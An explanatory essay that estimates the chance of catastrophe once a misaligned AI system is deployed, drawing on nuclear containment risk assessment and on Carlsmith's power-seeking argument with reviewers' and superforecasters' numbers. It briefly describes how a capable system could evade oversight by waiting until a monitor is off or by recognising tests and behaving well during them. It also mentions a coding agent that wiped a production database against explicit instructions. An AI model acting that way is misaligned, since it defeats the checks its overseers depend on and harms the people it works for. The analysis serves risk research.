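# How likely is catastrophe once a misaligned AI system has been deployed?

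## What the conditional probability is and where the idea comes from

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, in ways they would object to. People who study the danger from such systems mostly want to know how likely they are to cause a catastrophe, by which they usually mean a permanent loss of human control over the future. This would take two steps. First, someone has to deploy a misaligned system with real influence on the world. Then catastrophe has to follow despite efforts to prevent it. The conditional probability is the chance of the second step given the first, and people who agree about the first step can disagree widely about the second.

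Let M stand for misaligned deployment, the event that a misaligned system is running with real influence, and let C stand for catastrophe. Then

P(C) = P(M) × P(C|M)

where the upright bar means "given". P(M) covers everything up to the moment of deployment: how developers train a system, whether the training leaves it with the wrong aims, whether tests reveal this, and whether the company goes ahead regardless. P(C|M), or r for short, covers everything afterwards: what the system is able to do, whether anyone notices, and whether those who notice can still stop it. Strictly speaking, the product counts only the catastrophes that pass through M. Humanity could also lose control of its future in a war that ended civilisation, and a full account would add a term for that. Estimates of the risk from misaligned AI leave it out.

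An example with invented numbers shows how much the risk of catastrophe depends on r. Suppose the chance of a misaligned deployment is 10%. If r is 0.8, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, or about one in twelve. If r is 0.005, the risk is 0.05%, or one in two thousand. Two people could agree completely about how AI companies train and test their systems, yet reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of 160 because they disagree about r.

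r is an average over many kinds of misaligned system, from a chatbot that flatters its users to a system able to run a large company, and the chance of catastrophe varies hugely between them. If k is a kind of system, r is the sum over all kinds of P(k|M) × P(C|k), where P(k|M) is the share of misaligned deployments that are of kind k and P(C|k) is the chance of catastrophe from that kind. So r can change because defences improve or because the mix of systems changes.

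### Power-seeking systems and what stands in their way

Most misaligned behaviour is a nuisance at worst. Researchers worry mainly about power-seeking, which means trying to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from correction that humans did not mean to grant. The usual argument is that money, computing power and not being switched off are useful for almost any aim, so a system with the wrong aims may seek these things even though nobody trained it to. Researchers disagree about how strongly this holds for real systems.

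Power-seeking by a weak system would not matter much either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who set out the danger as a chain of premises, therefore limited his argument to systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which he calls APS systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it models the world well enough to represent what it would gain by having power over people. Most current arguments about r concern systems of roughly this sort, although the probability makes sense for any misaligned system.

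Downstream defences are anything that can still prevent catastrophe after a misaligned system is deployed. Some are deliberate, like monitoring software or a plan for shutting the system down. Others exist without anyone having designed them. For example, the system may need human workers to keep its data centres running, or rival AI systems may interfere with it.

A warning shot is a visible, limited failure that could prompt people to act before a worse one. Warning shots can lower r for later systems if people interpret them correctly and act on them.

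### Core damage and containment

Nuclear engineers have used the same two-factor split for decades and have put numbers on both factors. In their method, probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list what can go wrong in a plant, how likely each thing is and what the consequences would be. Level 1 of the assessment covers the accident up to reactor core damage, Level 2 covers it from there to the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 estimates the harm to people outside the plant.

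The result of Level 1 is the core damage frequency, expressed per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Core damage means the fuel has deteriorated so far that the radioactive material it releases could seriously affect public health if it escaped to the environment. The core damage frequency corresponds to P(M) because it measures how often something goes badly wrong inside the reactor, whether or not the public is then harmed.

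The containment building is a leak-tight shell around the reactor that stands between a damaged core and the public. *Issue 157*, a 1992 evaluation by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls it the "final barrier" to a release. According to figures compiled for the NRC in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 released about 0.55 terabecquerels of iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine, while Chernobyl released about 1.2 million terabecquerels in 1986. Both accidents wrecked the core, but Three Mile Island had a strong containment building and Chernobyl had nothing comparable.

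The conditional containment failure probability, the nuclear counterpart of r, is the chance that the containment fails, given core damage. In 1990 the NRC staff defined failure as uncontrolled leakage substantially greater than the design allows for, at any point after core damage begins. They concluded that the conditional probability of failure should not exceed about 0.1.

The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) traces that benchmark through the papers of the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The committee called for numerical safety goals in May 1979, weeks after Three Mile Island, which makes that accident a fair example of a warning shot that people acted on. In 1980 it proposed separate limits for preventing a core melt and for containing one, because it doubted that anyone could show, with high confidence, a melt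 frequency much below one in 10,000 reactor-years, given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple simultaneous failures. If prevention can be proved only up to a point, containment has to provide the remaining protection. In 1987 the committee recommended that there be "less than one chance in ten" of a large release across the whole family of core-melt scenarios.

In the NRC's *Evolutionary Light Water Reactor (LWR) Certification Issues* (1990), a memorandum to the staff about new reactor designs, the Commission approved 0.1 as a basis for guidance but said the staff should not impose it as a requirement in itself. Applicants could propose a different kind of test if it gave comparable protection. The figure is a regulator's target, not a measurement of how often containments fail, so it is not evidence of a typical value of r for AI.

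The same memorandum warns that the figure should not discourage accident prevention, because preventing accidents can raise it. In an invented example, a plant suffers mild core damage 9 times in 100,000 years, with a 1% chance of containment failure each time, and severe core damage once in 100,000 years, with a 50% chance. The conditional failure probability is about 0.06, which is within the benchmark. If the engineers eliminate the mild accidents, the plant is safer, but its conditional failure probability rises to 0.5 because only the severe accidents remain. The same can happen with AI. If better testing catches the clumsy misaligned systems but misses the capable ones, P(M) falls and r rises, yet the total risk goes down. Somebody who compares two values of r without checking P(M) can therefore conclude that the risk has risen when it has fallen.

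A plant with a low probability of core melt can also have a high probability of containment failure if a melt occurs. Preparatory work for *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), the NRC's study of five American plants, indicated that Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania had a relatively low probability of core melt, but that a large melt could severely challenge its containment. The NRC then examined all containments of that type, and later the other types, for possible improvements.

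A containment failure matters most when it happens before people have evacuated, so analysts now also use the large early release frequency. This is the frequency of rapid, unmitigated releases to the environment that happen before emergency measures outside the plant take effect, so that people nearby could soon fall ill or die. Whether a release is early therefore depends on the timing of the emergency response. In Siu and colleagues' table, evacuation at Fukushima began about 6 hours into the accident, and the first damaged reactor started releasing material at about 15 hours. They count Chernobyl as the only large early release on record.

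The measure came into use partly because an older one had proved unworkable. In 1986 the Commission proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define the term. According to the NRC history, the staff spent years trying to define it and got permission to stop in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the goal several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to serve. By 1997 the staff were using guidelines of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and one in 100,000 for large early release to judge changes to operating plants. A plant exactly at both values has a one-in-ten chance of a large early release given core damage.

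Real plants spread widely around these guidelines. Siu and colleagues collected the estimates that US operators had submitted, most of them from 2008 or later:

| Estimated events per million reactor-years | Reactors covered | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 61 | 4 | 50 | 100 |
| Large early release | 55 | 0.08 | 3 | 30 |

Dividing the median estimate for large early release by the median for core damage suggests that roughly 6% of core damage accidents would lead to a large early release. This is only a rough guide because the two rows cover different sets of reactors and the figure excludes slow or late containment failures. The spread is more informative. The highest core damage estimate is 25 times the lowest, and the highest large early release estimate is nearly 400 times the lowest. The estimates vary this much even though the reactors have broadly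 similar purposes and a single regulator, and the analysts had each plant's drawings.

### Two differences between a reactor and a misaligned system

Engineers can test a containment building, or at least the things that threaten it. One threat is direct containment heating, in which molten fuel bursts out of the reactor vessel under pressure and heats the surrounding air until the building may fail. *Resolution of the Direct Containment Heating Issue for All Westinghouse Plants* (1996), by Allen and Klamerus with M. M. Pilch at Sandia National Laboratories, estimated how much pressure such an event would produce in each of 41 plants and compared it with the pressure each building could withstand. The pressure models were based on experiments at two physical scales, using miniature copies of the compartments in actual plants. The estimated probability of containment failure was below 0.01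 for every plant. This covers only one mechanism, and others add to the total, but another laboratory could check the estimate.

Nuclear analysts can also compare their models with the accident record. Siu and colleagues count one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years of American operation, or about 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, roughly six times the median in the operators' models. Because this estimate rests on a single accident, the plausible range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000, which is consistent with the models. Siu and colleagues prefer the models because plants differ from one another and have changed since the accident in 1979.

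Nobody has observed a misaligned deployment leading to permanent loss of human control. Researchers can test single defences, such as whether a monitor catches a model told to misbehave, but they have no small-scale version of the whole sequence to test. It is hard to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, as nuclear power shows. American reactors have never had a large early release of radioactive material, and when Siu and colleagues estimated its frequency from that record, they got a range of 2 in a billion to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a factor of 50,000. They warn that such a result depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. The problem is worse for AI, because there is no agreed count of how many misaligned systems have been running, or for how long. Any value of r therefore rests mainly on argument.

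The other difference is that a capable misaligned system might look for weak points in its containment, which a reactor core does not do. Molten fuel exerts the same pressure whether the walls are strong or weak, so an analyst can estimate the load and the strength separately and then compare them. A monitor that works 99 hours in every 100 will be running for 99% of faults that strike at random, but it may be almost useless against a system that can tell when the monitor is off and is willing to wait. Test results may likewise provide almost no evidence if the system can recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

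Nuclear risk assessment mostly sets this kind of problem aside. Siu and colleagues note that the published uncertainty ranges for core damage typically leave out "security-related scenarios", meaning deliberate attack. For a power station that is a tolerable omission, because most of what can go wrong there involves no hostile intent. For a misaligned AI system that seeks power, opposition to the defences is the central case, and a method that assumed it away would make r look too small. (Some nuclear accidents do damage the core and defeat the containment through one cause, a tsunami for example, but even then nothing is choosing the cause.)

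How much this matters depends on how capable the system is. Many misaligned systems would be too limited to plan around defences, and the reactor is a reasonable guide for them. People can also adapt. Reactor operators can flood or vent a containment during an accident, and people facing a misaligned AI system could change their defences as they learned what it was doing, if they found out in time.

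## Deciding what counts as a misaligned deployment and as catastrophe

Estimating r requires defining two events, M and C. Researchers have no standard definition of either, just as the NRC had none for a "large release". Using one author's figures, set out below, r can be 0.65 or 0.05 depending on how M and C are defined, with no change in his beliefs about AI.

### What kind of system counts

A system can be disposed to seek power without ever trying to. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) calls a system "fully PS-aligned" (PS stands for power-seeking) if it would not seek power in misaligned ways on any physically possible input, and "practically PS-aligned" if it does not do so on the inputs it actually receives. For example, a system might keep a company's accounts and be disposed to move money to itself if the auditing software ever failed. If the software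 never fails, the system is practically but not fully PS-aligned, and an estimator has to decide whether deploying it counts as a misaligned deployment (M).

If a disposition to seek power is enough for a deployment to count as misaligned (M), then M is very likely once capable systems are in wide use, because Carlsmith expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult. The probability of catastrophe given M (r) is then lower, because it includes systems that never meet an occasion to act. If M requires an actual bid for power, those systems are excluded and r is higher. Carlsmith's own argument uses practical misalignment, meaning that the system will at some point meet an input on which it seeks power. This is a sensible concern but hard to check, since nobody knows at release what inputs a system will receive over the following years.

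The estimator also has to say how bad the system's aims must be. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned on the usual definitions. He argues that getting from misalignment to disempowerment requires a much stronger sense of the word, and he offers two. In "catastrophic underweighting", the system treats some kinds of human disempowerment as far less bad than they are. In "rapid swamping", it cares so much about some other goal that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reason to expect such systems. If M means misalignment in one of these strong senses, sharing his doubt lowers the estimate of P(M) but leaves r high.

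Restricting M to APS systems that seek power leaves out misaligned systems that do not. Carlsmith describes one that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should supply. It may do serious harm, but it is not trying to get more computing power or to stop engineers from replacing it, so it does not threaten humanity's whole future.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) restrict their scope similarly in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They leave out systems that are merely unpredictable, because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from. They also leave out "passive" loss of control, in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer oversee them. This could happen even if the systems had exactly the aims their developers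 intended, so it falls outside M and needs its own estimate.

It is unclear whether any system has already met a strict definition of M. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that would make a system hard to control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, in models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for six of the eight "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use. These studies therefore give little help in deciding whether strict M has already happened.

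### Where, when and how many

Carlsmith treats deployment as the point at which a system leaves the developer's testing environment and gains real-world influence, including through people who follow its instructions. He admits that this transition is often gradual. One hard case is a coding system that a company uses only internally, but that may be writing software the company later sells. Another is a system that breaks out of its training environment and starts acting in the world, which he calls "unintentional deployment".

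If an estimator leaves these cases out of M, a catastrophe that begins with an escape will appear in neither P(M) nor r and will need its own term. It is simpler to include them, which could raise or lower r. Developers can probably stop a system on their own computers more easily than one that thousands of customers are using, which would lower r. But a system that has broken out of a controlled environment is probably more capable than most misaligned systems, which would raise it.

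r can describe one misaligned system or all the misaligned systems that run over some period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that 500 of them run independently of one another. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. A company deciding whether to release one model needs the 0.1%, while a government deciding whether to regulate the industry needs the 39%. Real systems would not be independent. Copies of one model have the same aims and flaws, so it makes sense to count them as a single deployment.

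Carlsmith's figures cover all systems together. He asks what their power-seeking does "collectively" and "in aggregate", which means many uncoordinated systems could together pass his thresholds even if no single one did.

He also asks only about events before 2070, a date he chose so that many readers could expect to see his claims confirmed or refuted. A fixed end date makes r depend on when a system is deployed, since a system deployed in 2030 has forty years to cause a catastrophe and one deployed in 2069 has only one year. It is better to measure from deployment and ask what happens within, say, twenty years. The period should be long because a system with long-term aims may have reason to behave well for years, until a bid for power is worth the risk of detection. Measured over one year, r for such a system would look misleadingly small.

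### What counts as catastrophe

The easiest threshold to state is a sum of money. Carlsmith uses $1 trillion of total damage in 2021 dollars. He estimates that Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, Chernobyl about $770 billion and Covid-19 about $16 trillion in the United States alone. Covid-19 therefore far exceeded his threshold, and damage on that scale need not be permanent. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) sets the threshold for catastrophe at harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. He counts threats to humanity's long-term potential as a subset of catastrophes.

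Monetary cost is a poor measure of the most severe outcomes. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but only 12 were specific enough to estimate a cost. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the 12 scenarios ended in human extinction. The researchers left out disempowerment because it was too uncertain. It also seems hard to price, since people might lose all influence over the future while remaining rich.

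Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three permanent end states:

- **Human extinction:** no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- **Irreversible civilisational collapse:** people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- **Permanent human disempowerment:** humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, along with any realistic way of regaining it.

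They mainly argue that evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the others, and that evidence of severe disruption is not enough for any of them. People live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so even if every major institution were destroyed, it would take some further mechanism to kill everyone who was left. Even a population that could no longer have children would not yet be extinct.

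Anyone who claims that a collapse would be irreversible has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild, since a society that has not recovered after centuries might still recover later. A claim of permanent disempowerment also needs an explanation of why people could never take back the authority they had lost. Handing decisions to AI systems does not by itself make the loss permanent, because people may still be able to replace the systems or change their instructions.

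Disempowerment can also begin without a disaster. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system could gain most of its power peacefully, for example by selling goods and services that people want. Such a system might take control without ever doing $1 trillion of damage. Anyone who assumes that large, visible damage must come first will therefore miss some routes to disempowerment and underestimate r.

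The three end states can overlap, so their probabilities cannot simply be added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance given M is 3% for extinction, 5% for collapse and 10% for disempowerment. The chance of at least one is then between 10%, if extinction and collapse happen only alongside disempowerment, and 18%, if no two ever happen together. Sienicki and Sienicki add that figures with different time horizons or starting events cannot be combined. Their own framework starts from any hazardous process involving AI, including deliberate misuse by people, so a probability from it would not be r.

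### One person's r under several definitions

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and he gives each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. In April 2021 he put the chance that APS systems would become possible and affordable by 2070 at 65%, and the chance of strong incentives to build and deploy them at 80%. The other four premises are the ones that bear on r:

3. It will be "much harder" to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet if deployed, than to build ones that would do so but are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". Given premises 1 and 2: 40%.
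4. Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they "seek power in unintended and high-impact ways" because of problems with their objectives. His gauge of high impact is more than $1 trillion of damage in total. Given premises 1 to 3: 65%.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. Given premises 1 to 4: 40%.
6. "This disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe", by which he means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. Given premises 1 to 5: 95%.

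All six multiplied together come to about 5%. For r, suppose for the moment that M means premises 1 to 3 are true. The remaining probabilities then give several different answers:

| What has already happened | Outcome counted as C | Calculation | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises 1 to 3 | Over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Premises 1 to 3 | Permanent disempowerment | 0.65 × 0.40 | 0.26 |
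| Premises 1 to 3 | Existential catastrophe | 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Premises 1 to 4, so the damage is done | Existential catastrophe | 0.40 × 0.95 | 0.38 |

The largest drop in the table is between $1 trillion of damage and disempowerment. Carlsmith says the two are very far apart and that the world might start to respond effectively after a disaster on that scale, although he thinks the situation would look dire by then. The step from disempowerment to existential catastrophe hardly changes r, because he is 95% sure that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe (some people dispute this). The 0.38 is higher than the 0.25 only because it starts later in the same sequence, so two people quoting these figures could think they disagreed when they had the same beliefs.

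Premise 3 is about what is easy to build and tempting to deploy, and it could be true even if nobody deployed anything. Deployment enters only in premise 4, together with the power-seeking and the damage. The chain therefore only approximates r, though it does set limits on it. Let d be the chance that somebody deploys a practically PS-misaligned APS system, given premises 1 to 3. Every catastrophe in the chain involves such a deployment, so

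r = 0.247 / d

where 0.247 is the unrounded figure for existential catastrophe in the table. d cannot be lower than 0.65, because premise 4 includes a deployment and has a probability of 0.65. If d is 1, r is 0.25, and if d is 0.65, r is 0.38. Carlsmith gives no figure for d. He does expect the pull towards deployment to be strong, which suggests a high d and an r nearer to 0.25.

This still covers only worlds in which premise 3 is true. Somebody might deploy a misaligned system even if safe ones were just as easy to build, but r is probably lower in that case because a safe replacement would be available. Carlsmith's appendix shows how much the starting conditions matter. He gives a shorter version of the argument there that does not assume strong incentives to build APS systems, and he puts the chance that deployed misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe through disempowerment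 at 20%.

He describes all these numbers as unstable and subjective. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall risk ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his central estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, but the note gives only the new total, so it is unclear which premises he revised. If the whole increase came from the last three premises, the r of 0.25 would have risen to at least 0.48.

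### Loose and strict definitions of M

Official definitions of "loss of control" show how loosely M can be defined. In the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the term covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues say this arguably happens already, and mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. That incident would not meet the definition in the International AI Safety Report, which requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The EU definition is close to M and the Safety Report's is close to C, so a published probability of "loss of control" could be an estimate of either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a still broader definition, which ties control to people's ability to set goals and achieve them. By that definition,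 the potential for losing control to AI has existed for a long time.

If M means the deployment of any model with known unwanted behaviour, then M has already happened, so P(M) is 1 and P(C|M) equals P(C). In that case r is the overall risk of catastrophe, which is about 5% by 2070 on Carlsmith's 2021 figures, and it no longer measures how well the downstream defences work.

If the estimator counts each system separately, a broad definition of M pushes r towards zero. Suppose there are 1,000 misaligned deployments. In 998 of them the system flatters its users, cheats on tests or damages somebody's files, and has no chance of causing a catastrophe. The other two are capable power-seekers, each with a 25% chance. The average r is 0.0005. If M covers only the power-seekers, r is 0.25, which is 500 times higher, though the deployments themselves haven't changed. The long record of misaligned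 chatbots that did little harm is weak evidence about r for capable systems, because it mostly concerns systems like the 998.

A strict definition of M has the opposite problem. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) sets out the view that if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a human mind can) arrives and is misaligned, a catastrophic takeover is likely, because disempowering humanity would help with a wide range of misaligned aims. Anyone who rejects this view has to hold that such a system would be unlikely to seek excessive power. If M requires that much capability, r must be high for anyone who accepts the argument about aims. At the extreme, M could mean deploying a system that wants to take over the world and is able to. Then r would be 1 by definition, and all the disagreement would be about P(M).

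The definition of a misaligned deployment (M) should leave open whether the system succeeds and whether people have lost control of it. Uuk and colleagues point out that a misaligned system may still be controllable with good enough safety measures. If M already includes the failure of those measures, r, the probability of catastrophe (C) given M, won't reflect how well they work. One workable definition is that M happens when an advanced, planning, strategically aware (APS) system starts running with real influence, inside or outside the company that built it, and has aims that would lead it to seek power in situations it is likely to meet. C happens if humanity is permanently disempowered within twenty years of that. At the end of the twenty years, people would still have to judge whether the disempowerment was permanent.

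## Putting the published estimates on one scale

Most published forecasts about misaligned AI give the total risk of catastrophe by some date, not r. But if a forecaster has broken the total into steps, we can calculate r by multiplying the probabilities of only the steps that come after a misaligned system is likely to have been deployed.

Carlsmith's argument suits this comparison well because a dozen reviewers and a group of superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate forecasts) answered his six questions, one for each premise. Premises 1 to 3 cover the run-up to a misaligned deployment, and premises 4 to 6 cover the resulting damage, human disempowerment and whether that amounts to an existential catastrophe.

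Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later worked on the AI 2027 scenario, gave the first three premises 65%, 90% and 75%, which multiply to 0.44. He gave the last three 90%, 80% and 95%, so his r is about 0.68, the product of those three. All six multiply to 0.30, which is also the overall risk he gave for 2070.

All the answers to Carlsmith's questions date from 2021 to 2023, and some of the people who gave them have probably changed their minds since, as Carlsmith did in 2022.

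### The reviewers of Carlsmith's report

The table gives each reviewer's answers to premises 4 to 6 and the r that follows from them. It gives two versions of r because some people doubt that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The version that ends in disempowerment is closer to permanent loss of human control.

| Estimator | Over $1 trillion of damage | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe | r, ending in disempowerment | r, ending in existential catastrophe |
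|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | no answer | no answer | no answer | no answer | 0.95 (given directly) |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 98% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | no answer | 0.71 | at most 0.71 |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 95% | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 98% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 95% | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
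| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| First anonymous reviewer | 10% | 90% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Second anonymous reviewer | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.01 | below 0.00001 |
| Superforecasters, pooled (May 2023) | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.013 | 0.005 |

The second anonymous reviewer may have misread premise 6, so the last figure in that row deserves little weight. Ten of the twelve reviewers gave enough information to calculate r for existential catastrophe. The highest value is more than 600 times the lowest, and the median is 0.26, almost the same as Carlsmith's own figure. Thorstad's value is far below the others because of one answer, that a trillion dollars of damage is very unlikely to grow into permanent disempowerment.

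Reviewers can state the same overall risk for different reasons. David Wallace, a philosopher, and the first anonymous reviewer both put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 at 2%. Wallace thought people were unlikely to build APS systems by then, and his first three premises multiply to only 0.024. But if all three were true, he put the chance of disempowerment at 71%. The anonymous reviewer's first three premises multiply to 0.36, but this reviewer put r at only 0.06. A government that took Wallace's view would want to know early whether APS systems were coming and whether safe ones were hard to build, whereas the anonymous reviewer's view gives it more reason to rely on the downstream defences.

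Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gave a single 95% chance of existential catastrophe from deployed, misaligned APS systems instead of estimating premises 4 to 6 separately. His figure is comparable to the 20% that Carlsmith gave for the same step in the short version of the argument in his appendix.

Carlsmith's 20% is a little lower than the 25% that his longer argument implies. Only part of the difference arises because the short version does not assume strong incentives to build APS systems. Even if catastrophe were impossible without strong incentives, his longer answers would imply at least 23% from the short version's starting point (0.80 × 0.40 × 0.247 ÷ 0.35, where 0.35 is his short-version figure for the difficulty of alignment). The remaining gap of three points is small for numbers he calls unstable, and he admits he had grown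 used to thinking in terms of the longer version.

### Why Carlsmith chose 40% for disempowerment

Carlsmith's 40% is a compromise between hopeful and pessimistic considerations. On the hopeful side, a system that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to large organisations with good technology, including AI systems that do what people want. It may need computing power, money, laboratories or factories, and some of these are hard to acquire unnoticed. After a serious incident, people could recall products, pass laws or ban whole classes of system. Carlsmith cites nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back after well-publicised accidents.

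On the other hand, capabilities might rise too quickly for anyone to learn from the early failures. Safe methods may also cost more or work less well, in which case careful developers lose ground to careless ones even when everybody can see the danger. Carlsmith compares this with climate change, where decades of warnings have not produced an adequate response.

The 40% is also conditional on earlier protections having failed. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots before any failure on the trillion-dollar scale, so by the time premise 4 is true, people have already missed or mishandled them. The 40% is therefore not an estimate of how likely the first misaligned system is to cause disempowerment.

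### Two reasons why the table's values are low

Premise 4 covers both deployment and the damage that follows. In the table, all doubt about premise 4 counts as confidence that defences would prevent the damage, so the table's values are the lowest the answers allow. Leaving premise 4 out gives the highest values.

The choice makes a large difference for the first anonymous reviewer, whose r could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.63. For Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on AI 2027, r ranges only from 0.84 to 0.93 because he was nearly certain of premise 4. Thorstad's r ranges from 0.0015 to 0.005, far below the others either way. The superforecasters' pooled figure could be as high as 0.02.

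The table also counts only disempowerment that follows a trillion dollars of damage. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that whenever a calculation counts only outcomes that follow a specified disaster, the full probability needs a second term for permanent outcomes that happen without that disaster, such as a gradual loss of human influence. Leaving the term out requires explicitly assuming that its probability is zero. Carlsmith's premises don't include this term, although he said he would raise his overall estimate by a percentage point or two for scenarios that did not fit them.

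### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Carlsmith, paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to put his questions to superforecasters. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them also experts in AI, read the report and answered nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers, each working alone. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where the forecasters could work as a team and challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. In May 2023 the company reopened the questions for a final round and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

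The individual answers from September 2022 range very widely. On disempowerment, given the earlier premises, the lowest was 0% and the highest 70%. Seven of the 21 gave 1% or less, and nine gave 20% or more. Answers to premise 4 ranged from 0.001% to 100%. Multiplying each person's last three answers gives r for existential catastrophe:

| r implied by one person's answers | Number of superforecasters |
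|---|---|
| Above 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 8 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 4 |
| Below 0.001 | 7 |

One of the seven at the bottom gave 0% for disempowerment, which makes r zero. Another gave only upper limits for premises 5 and 6, which still put r below 0.001. The median of the 21 values is about 0.01. The two highest are about 0.2, slightly below Carlsmith's own figure, so all 21 were more optimistic than he was on this measure.

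The ten AI experts had a median r of about 0.003, and the other eleven had a median of about 0.05. The groups are too small to show that knowing more about AI lowers people's estimates of r, but the results don't support the idea that superforecasters gave low estimates only because they were unfamiliar with the field.

Multiplying the median answers for premises 4 to 6 (30%, 13.5% and 76.5%) gives 0.031, about three times the median of the individual values. The results differ because different people were in the middle on each question. One forecaster, for example, gave disempowerment 50% but a trillion dollars of damage only 2%. The median of the individual values better summarizes what these people believed about r, because each value comes from one person's consistent set of assumptions.

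By May 2023 the pooled answers were 25%, 5% and 40%, so r is 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.005. These are medians of separate answers, so the same caution applies. New people had also joined, so the change since 2022 is not evidence that discussion lowered anyone's estimate.

Carlsmith's r of 0.25 is about 49 times the pooled figure. Disempowerment accounts for a factor of 8, the premise of a trillion dollars of damage for a factor of 2.6, and the last premise for a factor of 2.4. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, where their answers of 80%, 90% and 58% multiply to 0.42, twice his 0.21. They thought the conditions for a misaligned deployment were fairly likely to arise, and were optimistic almost entirely about what would happen afterwards.

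Carlsmith changed his view only somewhat in response. He had not found the written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He also regarded the last premise as largely a matter of ethics, which is a fair objection. If C means permanent disempowerment, the last premise is unnecessary, and the gap between his estimate and the superforecasters' shrinks from a factor of 49 to about 21.

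### When the total and the steps disagree

Dividing a forecaster's stated overall risk by the product of their probabilities for the first three premises gives another estimate of r. This estimate roughly matches the table for Lifland, Levinstein, Nanda and several others, but it differs for the superforecasters. Their pooled overall risk was 1% by 2070, while their six pooled answers multiply to only 0.2%. Dividing 1% by 0.42, the product for their first three premises, gives an r of 0.024, nearly five times the 0.005 in the table.

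For some individual forecasters, the multiplied answers and the stated total differ much more. One of the 21 gave answers to premises 4 to 6 that multiply to 0.006, but put the overall risk at 15%, which would require an r of about 0.22. Kokotajlo put the overall risk at 65%, but his answers to the first three premises multiply to 0.52. That would require an r of 1.25, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Either his total includes catastrophes that don't pass through all of Carlsmith's premises, or his separate answers were lower than what he really believed. The table uses the multiplied figures throughout because they at least describe the same sequence of events for every forecaster.

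A separate question in the superforecaster project provides another check on the 0.005. Forecasters estimated the chance that loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. Their pooled estimate was 6%. Such a catastrophe requires an AI system that people cannot control, so the 6% is roughly the chance that such a system is running multiplied by the chance that catastrophe follows. The first chance cannot exceed 1, so the second must be at least 0.06.

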